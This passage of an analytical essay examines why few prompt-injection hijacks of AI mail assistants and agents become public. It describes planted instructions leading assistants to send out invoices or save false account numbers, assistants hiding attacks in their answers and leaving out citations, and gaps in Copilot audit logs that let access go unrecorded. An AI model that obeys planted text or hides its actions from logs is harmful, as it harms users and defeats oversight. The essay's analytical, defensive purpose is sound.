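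A criminal also doesn't have to choose, as Barracuda's phishing email with one lure for the person and another for the assistant shows. Adding the second lure costs almost nothing, apart from the risk that a filter notices it. Wilson points out that it is much easier to detect text that someone has hidden from the reader than to decide whether a sentence is a malicious prompt. If hidden text causes filters to block an extra share $d$ of a campaign that would otherwise earn $Y$, adding it makes sense only when the expected gain from assistants, $G$, satisfies

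$$G > dY$$

A hypothetical campaign would earn $10,000 from people. If hidden text causes filters to stop 5% more of its emails, the attacker loses $500, so adding the text is worthwhile only if assistants bring in more than that. This could explain why most phishing emails still don't target assistants, because even a small $d$ reduces earnings while $G$ is uncertain. This is only a model, though, and a visible payload that reads like office correspondence would avoid most of the loss.

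### How long the premises will hold

The refusal premise is the best supported, and it is getting stronger for the newest models. On the same benchmark, the attack success rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% to 2.0% in one generation of Claude Opus, and OpenAI reports a similar drop from Sol to Astra. These gains help users of those models more than they help a company that built an email summariser on a cheap model two years ago and has not updated it since. Even for the newest models, if the success rate fell tenfold but attackers sent ten times as many payloads, the number of successful attacks would stay the same.

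The current figures will also go out of date. Dziemian and colleagues say this happens quickly with static security tests because attackers adapt, which is why Gray Swan keeps running new rounds. It has since announced a three-week public bounty for indirect injections against production agents, meaning the model and the software around it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* calls it the largest and most realistic challenge of its kind, although Reflection is one of the sponsors. Results from complete products would test the argument much better than attack success rates for models alone.

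The limits on what agents can do will probably weaken first. Companies sell agents on the promise that they will finish tasks without constant approval, and each new connection to a bank, a shop or a payment service raises $c$. If Menlo repeats its survey and finds that the 20% figure for financial accounts has doubled, this premise will be much weaker, regardless of the models' refusal rates. Firm spending limits and approvals that the agent can't bypass would partly preserve it.

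Fixes for individual bugs should stay quick as long as researchers keep finding the bugs before criminals do. It is hardest to predict how long the premise about incentives will hold, because it could fail without any change in the assistants. A cheap kit that adds a tested payload to ordinary phishing emails would be enough to make it fail, and according to Wilson, people already sell tools of this general kind.

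## The argument that successful attacks go unseen

The rival explanation for the short list of losses is that criminals have hijacked many assistants and hardly anyone has found out. A hijack becomes public only if someone notices that something is wrong, traces it to text that an assistant read, and reports it, and someone then publishes the report. Cases can drop out at each step. The percentages below are invented to show how quickly the number of cases can shrink.

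| Step | Share of remaining cases that pass | Cases left out of 1,000 hijacks |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices | 10% | 100 |
| Someone traces the harm to the assistant | 20% | 20 |
| The victim reports it | 50% | 10 |
| Someone publishes the report | 20% | 2 |

The last two rates together mean that 10% of the traced cases become public. If $H$ is the number of hijacks and $n$, $t$, $r$ and $p$ are the four rates, the expected number of public cases is

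$$C = H \times n \times t \times r \times p$$

None of these rates looks absurd, yet 998 of the 1,000 cases never become public. The result depends heavily on the guesses. If victims noticed half of the hijacks instead of a tenth, there would be ten public cases instead of two. Two public cases would therefore imply 1,000 hijacks if victims notice a tenth of them, but only 200 if they notice half. Nobody appears to have measured any of the four rates for mail assistants, so the argument rests on indirect evidence about each step.

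### What a victim would notice

After the theft in the invented example, Dana still has all her invoices and a normal summary of her mail. The message that sent the invoices out may be in her sent folder, but she may never look there. Other attacks leave even less evidence. In ShadowLeak, the request that carried the data came from OpenAI's own servers, and none of Gibney's ten altered summaries contained any sign that something was wrong.

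Hiding an attack from the user is harder than this suggests. In Gray Swan's competition, when Claude Opus 4.5 carried out the harmful action, its answer hid the attack only about a quarter of the time. In the rest, an attentive user could have noticed something odd. But real users may skim the answer, or never see it if the assistant runs on a schedule.

Victims are much more likely to notice missing money than copied data. If Dana pays a false account, the real supplier will ask for its money, perhaps a month later.

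The delay can be longer if the assistant has a memory, meaning notes that it keeps from one conversation to the next. In memory poisoning, planted text gets the assistant to save a false fact or an instruction for later use. David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the security company Conscia, explains in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* that the assistant may act on the note weeks afterwards, in a conversation that has nothing to do with the attacker. Dana's assistant might save a supplier's "new" account number in March and supply it in June, when she has forgotten the email. The attack may also involve no malware or stolen password for ordinary security tools to find.

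Kasabji says researchers are still the main people demonstrating this technique. However, Microsoft has already caught 31 companies using "Summarize with AI" buttons to try to plant notes in real users' assistants. The companies wanted publicity rather than money, but a thief could use the same method.

### What the logs can show

Someone who suspects the assistant then needs to find out what it read and did. Microsoft gives business customers an audit log for Copilot. Each entry records who used Copilot, when, and in which application, along with the emails and files Copilot accessed and whether it read, created or changed them. If Dana's firm used Copilot, the log could provide a strong clue by showing that a request to summarise unread mail led Copilot to open a newsletter and then a batch of old invoices.

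The entry identifies the user's request and Copilot's answer by number. According to Microsoft, investigators need a separate compliance tool, with the right permissions and policies enabled, to read the text of either. They would also have to find the newsletter, which Dana may have deleted.

The log has a field called XPIADetected, which shows whether Microsoft's software detected an indirect prompt injection in something Copilot accessed. An injection that gets past the detector does not set this flag, so a customer who searches for flagged entries will miss the attacks most likely to have worked.

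Searching without the flag takes more effort. Microsoft explains that to filter entries by the email or file Copilot accessed, an administrator has to export the results and filter them offline. A company with 500 employees who each ask Copilot 20 questions a day would produce 10,000 entries daily, and few companies would read through them without a reason.

The entries also expire after 180 days, or 365 days with a more expensive licence, according to Topedia's *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview* (2026). If an assistant saved a poisoned note in January and made a payment because of it in August, a company with the 180-day limit could see the payment but not where the note came from. Kasabji recommends avoiding this problem by storing the origin and date of every memory with the memory itself.

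Google Workspace administrators can also see records of Gemini use, and OpenAI's Enterprise customers can export conversations through a compliance interface. Someone with a personal account has little beyond their own chat history.

Logs can also be incomplete. On 4 July 2025 Zack Korman of the security training company Pistachio noticed that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without logging that it had opened the file. He could cause this by asking Copilot not to link to the file. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* adds that Michael Bargury, of the security company Zenity, had reported the problem a year earlier. Microsoft fixed it in August 2025 but told Korman it did not plan to inform customers.

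heise online's *AI assistant* points out that a bribed employee could have used the flaw to take information undetected. Korman typed his requests himself, so his test does not show that a planted email could have had the same effect. It seems possible, given that the EchoLeak email persuaded Copilot to leave it out of the citations. The more general problem is that Korman was not looking for a flaw when he found this one. If entries went missing by chance, companies that used Copilot before the fix may have incomplete records without any attack having taken place.

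A second gap affected Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. Datadog's *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) found that four kinds of administrative change left no log entry in August and September 2025. Someone with editing rights could have opened an agent to anonymous users, turned off the recording of its conversations and extracted its data without leaving a trace. Microsoft fixed the logging of all four in October, but Datadog later found that it had become unreliable again for two of them. In March 2026 Microsoft said its engineers could not reproduce the problem. The gap makes an empty log weaker evidence that no attack took place. It reveals little about how often injections go untraced, because exploiting it requires editing rights, which a stranger sending an email does not have.

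### Who has to be told

Data protection and securities laws require companies to disclose some incidents, but the required details mostly concern the harm rather than the method. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company must notify the authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The notice must describe the nature of the breach, its likely consequences and the company's response, with approximate numbers of people and records where possible. A firm in Dana's position could write that an outsider had obtained customer invoices by email, without mentioning prompt injection. The notice goes to the authority, not to the public.

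Rules that the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023 require a listed company to disclose a cybersecurity incident in a public filing within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. The company has to describe the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope, timing and impact, but it can do so without explaining how an assistant came to send a file. Dana's firm is not listed on a stock exchange, and a large company would probably not consider a $30,000 loss material.

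The EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. These include deaths, serious damage to health or property, and breaches of fundamental rights law. An assistant that summarises office mail would not normally count as high-risk. Companies that make the most capable general-purpose models have a separate reporting duty under the Act, but it also covers only serious incidents, and they do not have to publish their reports.

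None of these duties reveals a hijack that nobody has noticed. They could still lead to a public case if a breach was large and the company chose to name the cause, which it is free to do.

Individuals and small firms in the United States are more likely to complain to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. Complainants describe what happened in their own words, so someone who knew about an injection could mention it. But the FBI's list of the ten costliest crime types in 2025 has no category for prompt injection. If an injection led to a payment to a false supplier, it would probably be counted as business email compromise, which accounted for $3 billion in losses.

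The FBI's 2025 report was the first to track AI as a separate descriptor, according to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*. That descriptor doesn't isolate prompt injection either. PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams* reports that it covers the 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, about 2% of the million or so the FBI received that year. Much of the money was lost to investment scams in which criminals used AI to deceive people. A prompt injection victim who didn't suspect the assistant would have had no reason to mention AI, and one who did would be counted with people fooled by a cloned voice. The FBI says the figures could be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, but the missing cases don't necessarily involve hijacked assistants.

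### Flaws that never enter the catalogue

A missing CVE entry can leave thefts undiscovered, because customers who never learn of a flaw have no reason to search their logs for signs that someone exploited it. The effect is indirect, since a CVE entry describes the flaw and does not list victims.

Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024) explains that for years suppliers of cloud services, which run on the supplier's own computers, generally did not disclose flaws they had fixed unless customers had to do something. In June 2024 Microsoft promised to issue CVEs for critical cloud flaws even when customers had nothing to install, which is why EchoLeak has a CVE number. Google Cloud adopted a similar policy, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Cloud to Assign CVEs to Critical Vulnerabilities*. A July 2026 entry in Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* gives a CVE number for a critical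 flaw that Google had already fixed for everyone.

Both promises cover only critical flaws. Microsoft first told Korman that it issued CVEs only when customers had to act. When he pointed to the 2024 policy, Microsoft replied that it had rated the audit log flaw "important", one level below critical. Korman accepts that this follows the policy but thinks the policy is wrong, because customers needed to assess how the gaps in their own records affected them.

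The catalogue's rules partly support him. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August 2026, recommend an entry if a flaw could cause significant harm or if anyone other than the supplier needs to act or assess the risk. They also forbid using the type of technology, such as cloud or AI, as the only basis for the decision. The supplier usually gets the first chance to assign a number. If the flaw is already public and the supplier refuses or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising organisation has to decide whether the flaw should get one. A supplier therefore can't block an entry on its own, but most of the rules are recommendations, and someone has to pursue the case.

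Prompt injection is hard to classify under these rules. They advise against treating a way around an "inherently imperfect" detection method as a vulnerability, unless the method is fundamentally ineffective or has a specific flaw. That could easily exclude a case where a classifier misses one carefully worded email. EchoLeak was easier to catalogue because it also used ordinary bugs, such as a link filter's failure to recognise one way of writing an address.

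OWASP's quarterly round-up of AI security incidents for 1 January to 11 April 2026 lists eight major incidents, only one of which had a CVE. OWASP says the report is not meant to be exhaustive, and the eight selected cases are not a random sample. SC Media's *AI-driven attacks target governments, cloud agents, supply chains* adds that many of the risks came from bad settings, excessive permissions and poor design rather than traditional software bugs.

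Some of the eight incidents would not belong in the catalogue under any policy. In one, attackers used Claude and ChatGPT to help them break into Mexican government agencies, exposing about 150 GB of tax and voter data. The AI systems were the attackers' tools, so the missing CVE is not a sign of an unrecorded prompt injection. OWASP's count shows that the catalogue is a poor guide to AI incidents, but the count can't be used to estimate how many prompt injections have gone unrecorded.

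### What "no customers were affected" can rest on

Suppliers often reassure customers when they announce a fix. Google Cloud wrote in its *Security Bulletins* in September 2025 that it had fixed flaws in Looker Studio, its reporting tool, and had "found no evidence of exploitation". According to Ravia, Microsoft made a stronger claim about EchoLeak, that no customers were affected.

A supplier could have good grounds for such a statement, because it can search all its customers' records at once and knows from the researchers' report what to look for. EchoLeak sent stolen data through a Microsoft Teams service to an outside server, so Microsoft might have been able to search for image requests that took this route. A supplier with less information might mean only that no customer had complained.

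Even a proper search has limits. The flaw may have existed before the oldest surviving records, and an attacker may have used a different route from the researchers. If a search would detect a share $d$ of the cases, and there were $k$ independent cases, the chance that it finds none is

$$(1-d)^k$$

A search that detects half of all attacks would miss all of them 12.5% of the time if there were three, but almost never if there were 20. Finding no attacks is therefore stronger evidence against widespread use than against a few careful attacks.

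The law also gives suppliers a reason not to hide attacks. Under the GDPR, a company that processes personal data for a customer has to tell the customer promptly once it becomes aware of a breach. If Microsoft had found victims in Europe, it could not have lawfully kept this from them. This makes a lie unlikely, but it doesn't make the search any more thorough, because the duty covers only breaches the supplier knows about. Microsoft could settle most of the doubt by publishing which records it searched and how far back they went.

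### Why the hidden number may still be small

The evidence makes it plausible that victims miss many thefts of data and that investigators fail to trace others. It is much weaker support for the claim that known attacks go unpublished. Security companies earn money by showing that a threat is real, and they don't need a victim's permission to describe a case without naming anyone. Forever Security published the AGENTS.md attack without naming its customer, and Merveille did the same with his story about the disabled logs. If security companies had found dozens of hijacks among their customers, more anonymous reports would probably have appeared. Confidentiality agreements may prevent some, but probably not nearly all.

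Many successful hijacks should leave even more failed attempts. If assistants obey 1% of the payloads they read, 1,000 hijacks would require about 100,000 payloads. Mail filters can catch a payload whether or not its recipient notices it, yet email security companies have published only a few examples written for mail assistants. This reply is weaker for payloads that work reliably and read like ordinary correspondence, because attackers would need fewer copies and filters would miss a larger share of them.

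Size matters too. A company that loses several million dollars will usually hire investigators, and its bank, insurer and perhaps the police will ask questions. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that victims notice 95% of large thefts, trace half of those and report 80% of the traced cases, and that half of the reports become public. The combined rate is

$$0.95 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.19$$

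which is 95 times the rate in the first example. On these figures, ten large thefts would produce about two public cases. The argument from invisibility therefore explains missing reports of small losses and copied files much better than it explains missing reports of large thefts.

The most serious weakness of the argument is that silence fits any number of hijacks, including none. Someone who believes in thousands of hidden cases can explain an empty record by lowering one of the four rates. Silence is still some evidence, and its strength depends on how visible hijacks are. With the first set of invented rates, the chance that 1,000 hijacks would produce no public case is

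$$(1-0.002)^{1000} \approx 13.5\%$$

An empty record would then be about seven times as likely if there had been no hijacks as if there had been 1,000. If only one hijack in 5,000 became public, there would be an 82% chance of an empty record even after 1,000 hijacks, so an empty record would be very weak evidence that there had been none. People who disagree about the number of hidden hijacks therefore mostly disagree about how often hijacks become public, which can't be determined from the public record.

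Reporting errors can also make the problem look bigger than it is. Barracuda's test with a $247,500 transfer could easily be mistaken for a real theft, and the thief in the AIXBT case had already broken into the bot's dashboard. The AI Incident Database's entry on the audit log flaw, *Incident 1218*, lists Copilot's business customers among those allegedly harmed, although Korman described no case of anyone using the flaw to steal something. A careless count of incidents could include all three and still miss the hijacks that nobody noticed.

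### Why so many known cases involve cryptocurrency

Cryptocurrency thefts pass the four steps more easily than most incidents, because anyone can look up the transfers on a public ledger. In the theft from Grok's wallet, the instruction was public too, so strangers could notice the theft, work out the cause and publish an estimate of the loss without waiting for a victim to come forward. When a firm loses invoices through a mail assistant, no such evidence is public.

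The high share of cryptocurrency cases in the public record is therefore a poor guide to where hijacks happen, though visibility may not fully explain that share. Cryptocurrency agents can spend money directly, and nobody can normally reverse a transfer, so thieves have more reason to attack them than to attack a program that summarises mail.

Payments by agents that control a wallet are mostly visible on public ledgers, which provides a rough check on the claim that many successful attacks go unseen. Only two thefts by prompt injection from Grok's wallet are known. If hijacks of agents that hold money were very common, more such thefts should have appeared on the ledgers. Extending this check to email assistants would require knowing how many agents control a wallet and how many strangers have tried to rob them. The check also can't detect an attack that only copies someone's email.
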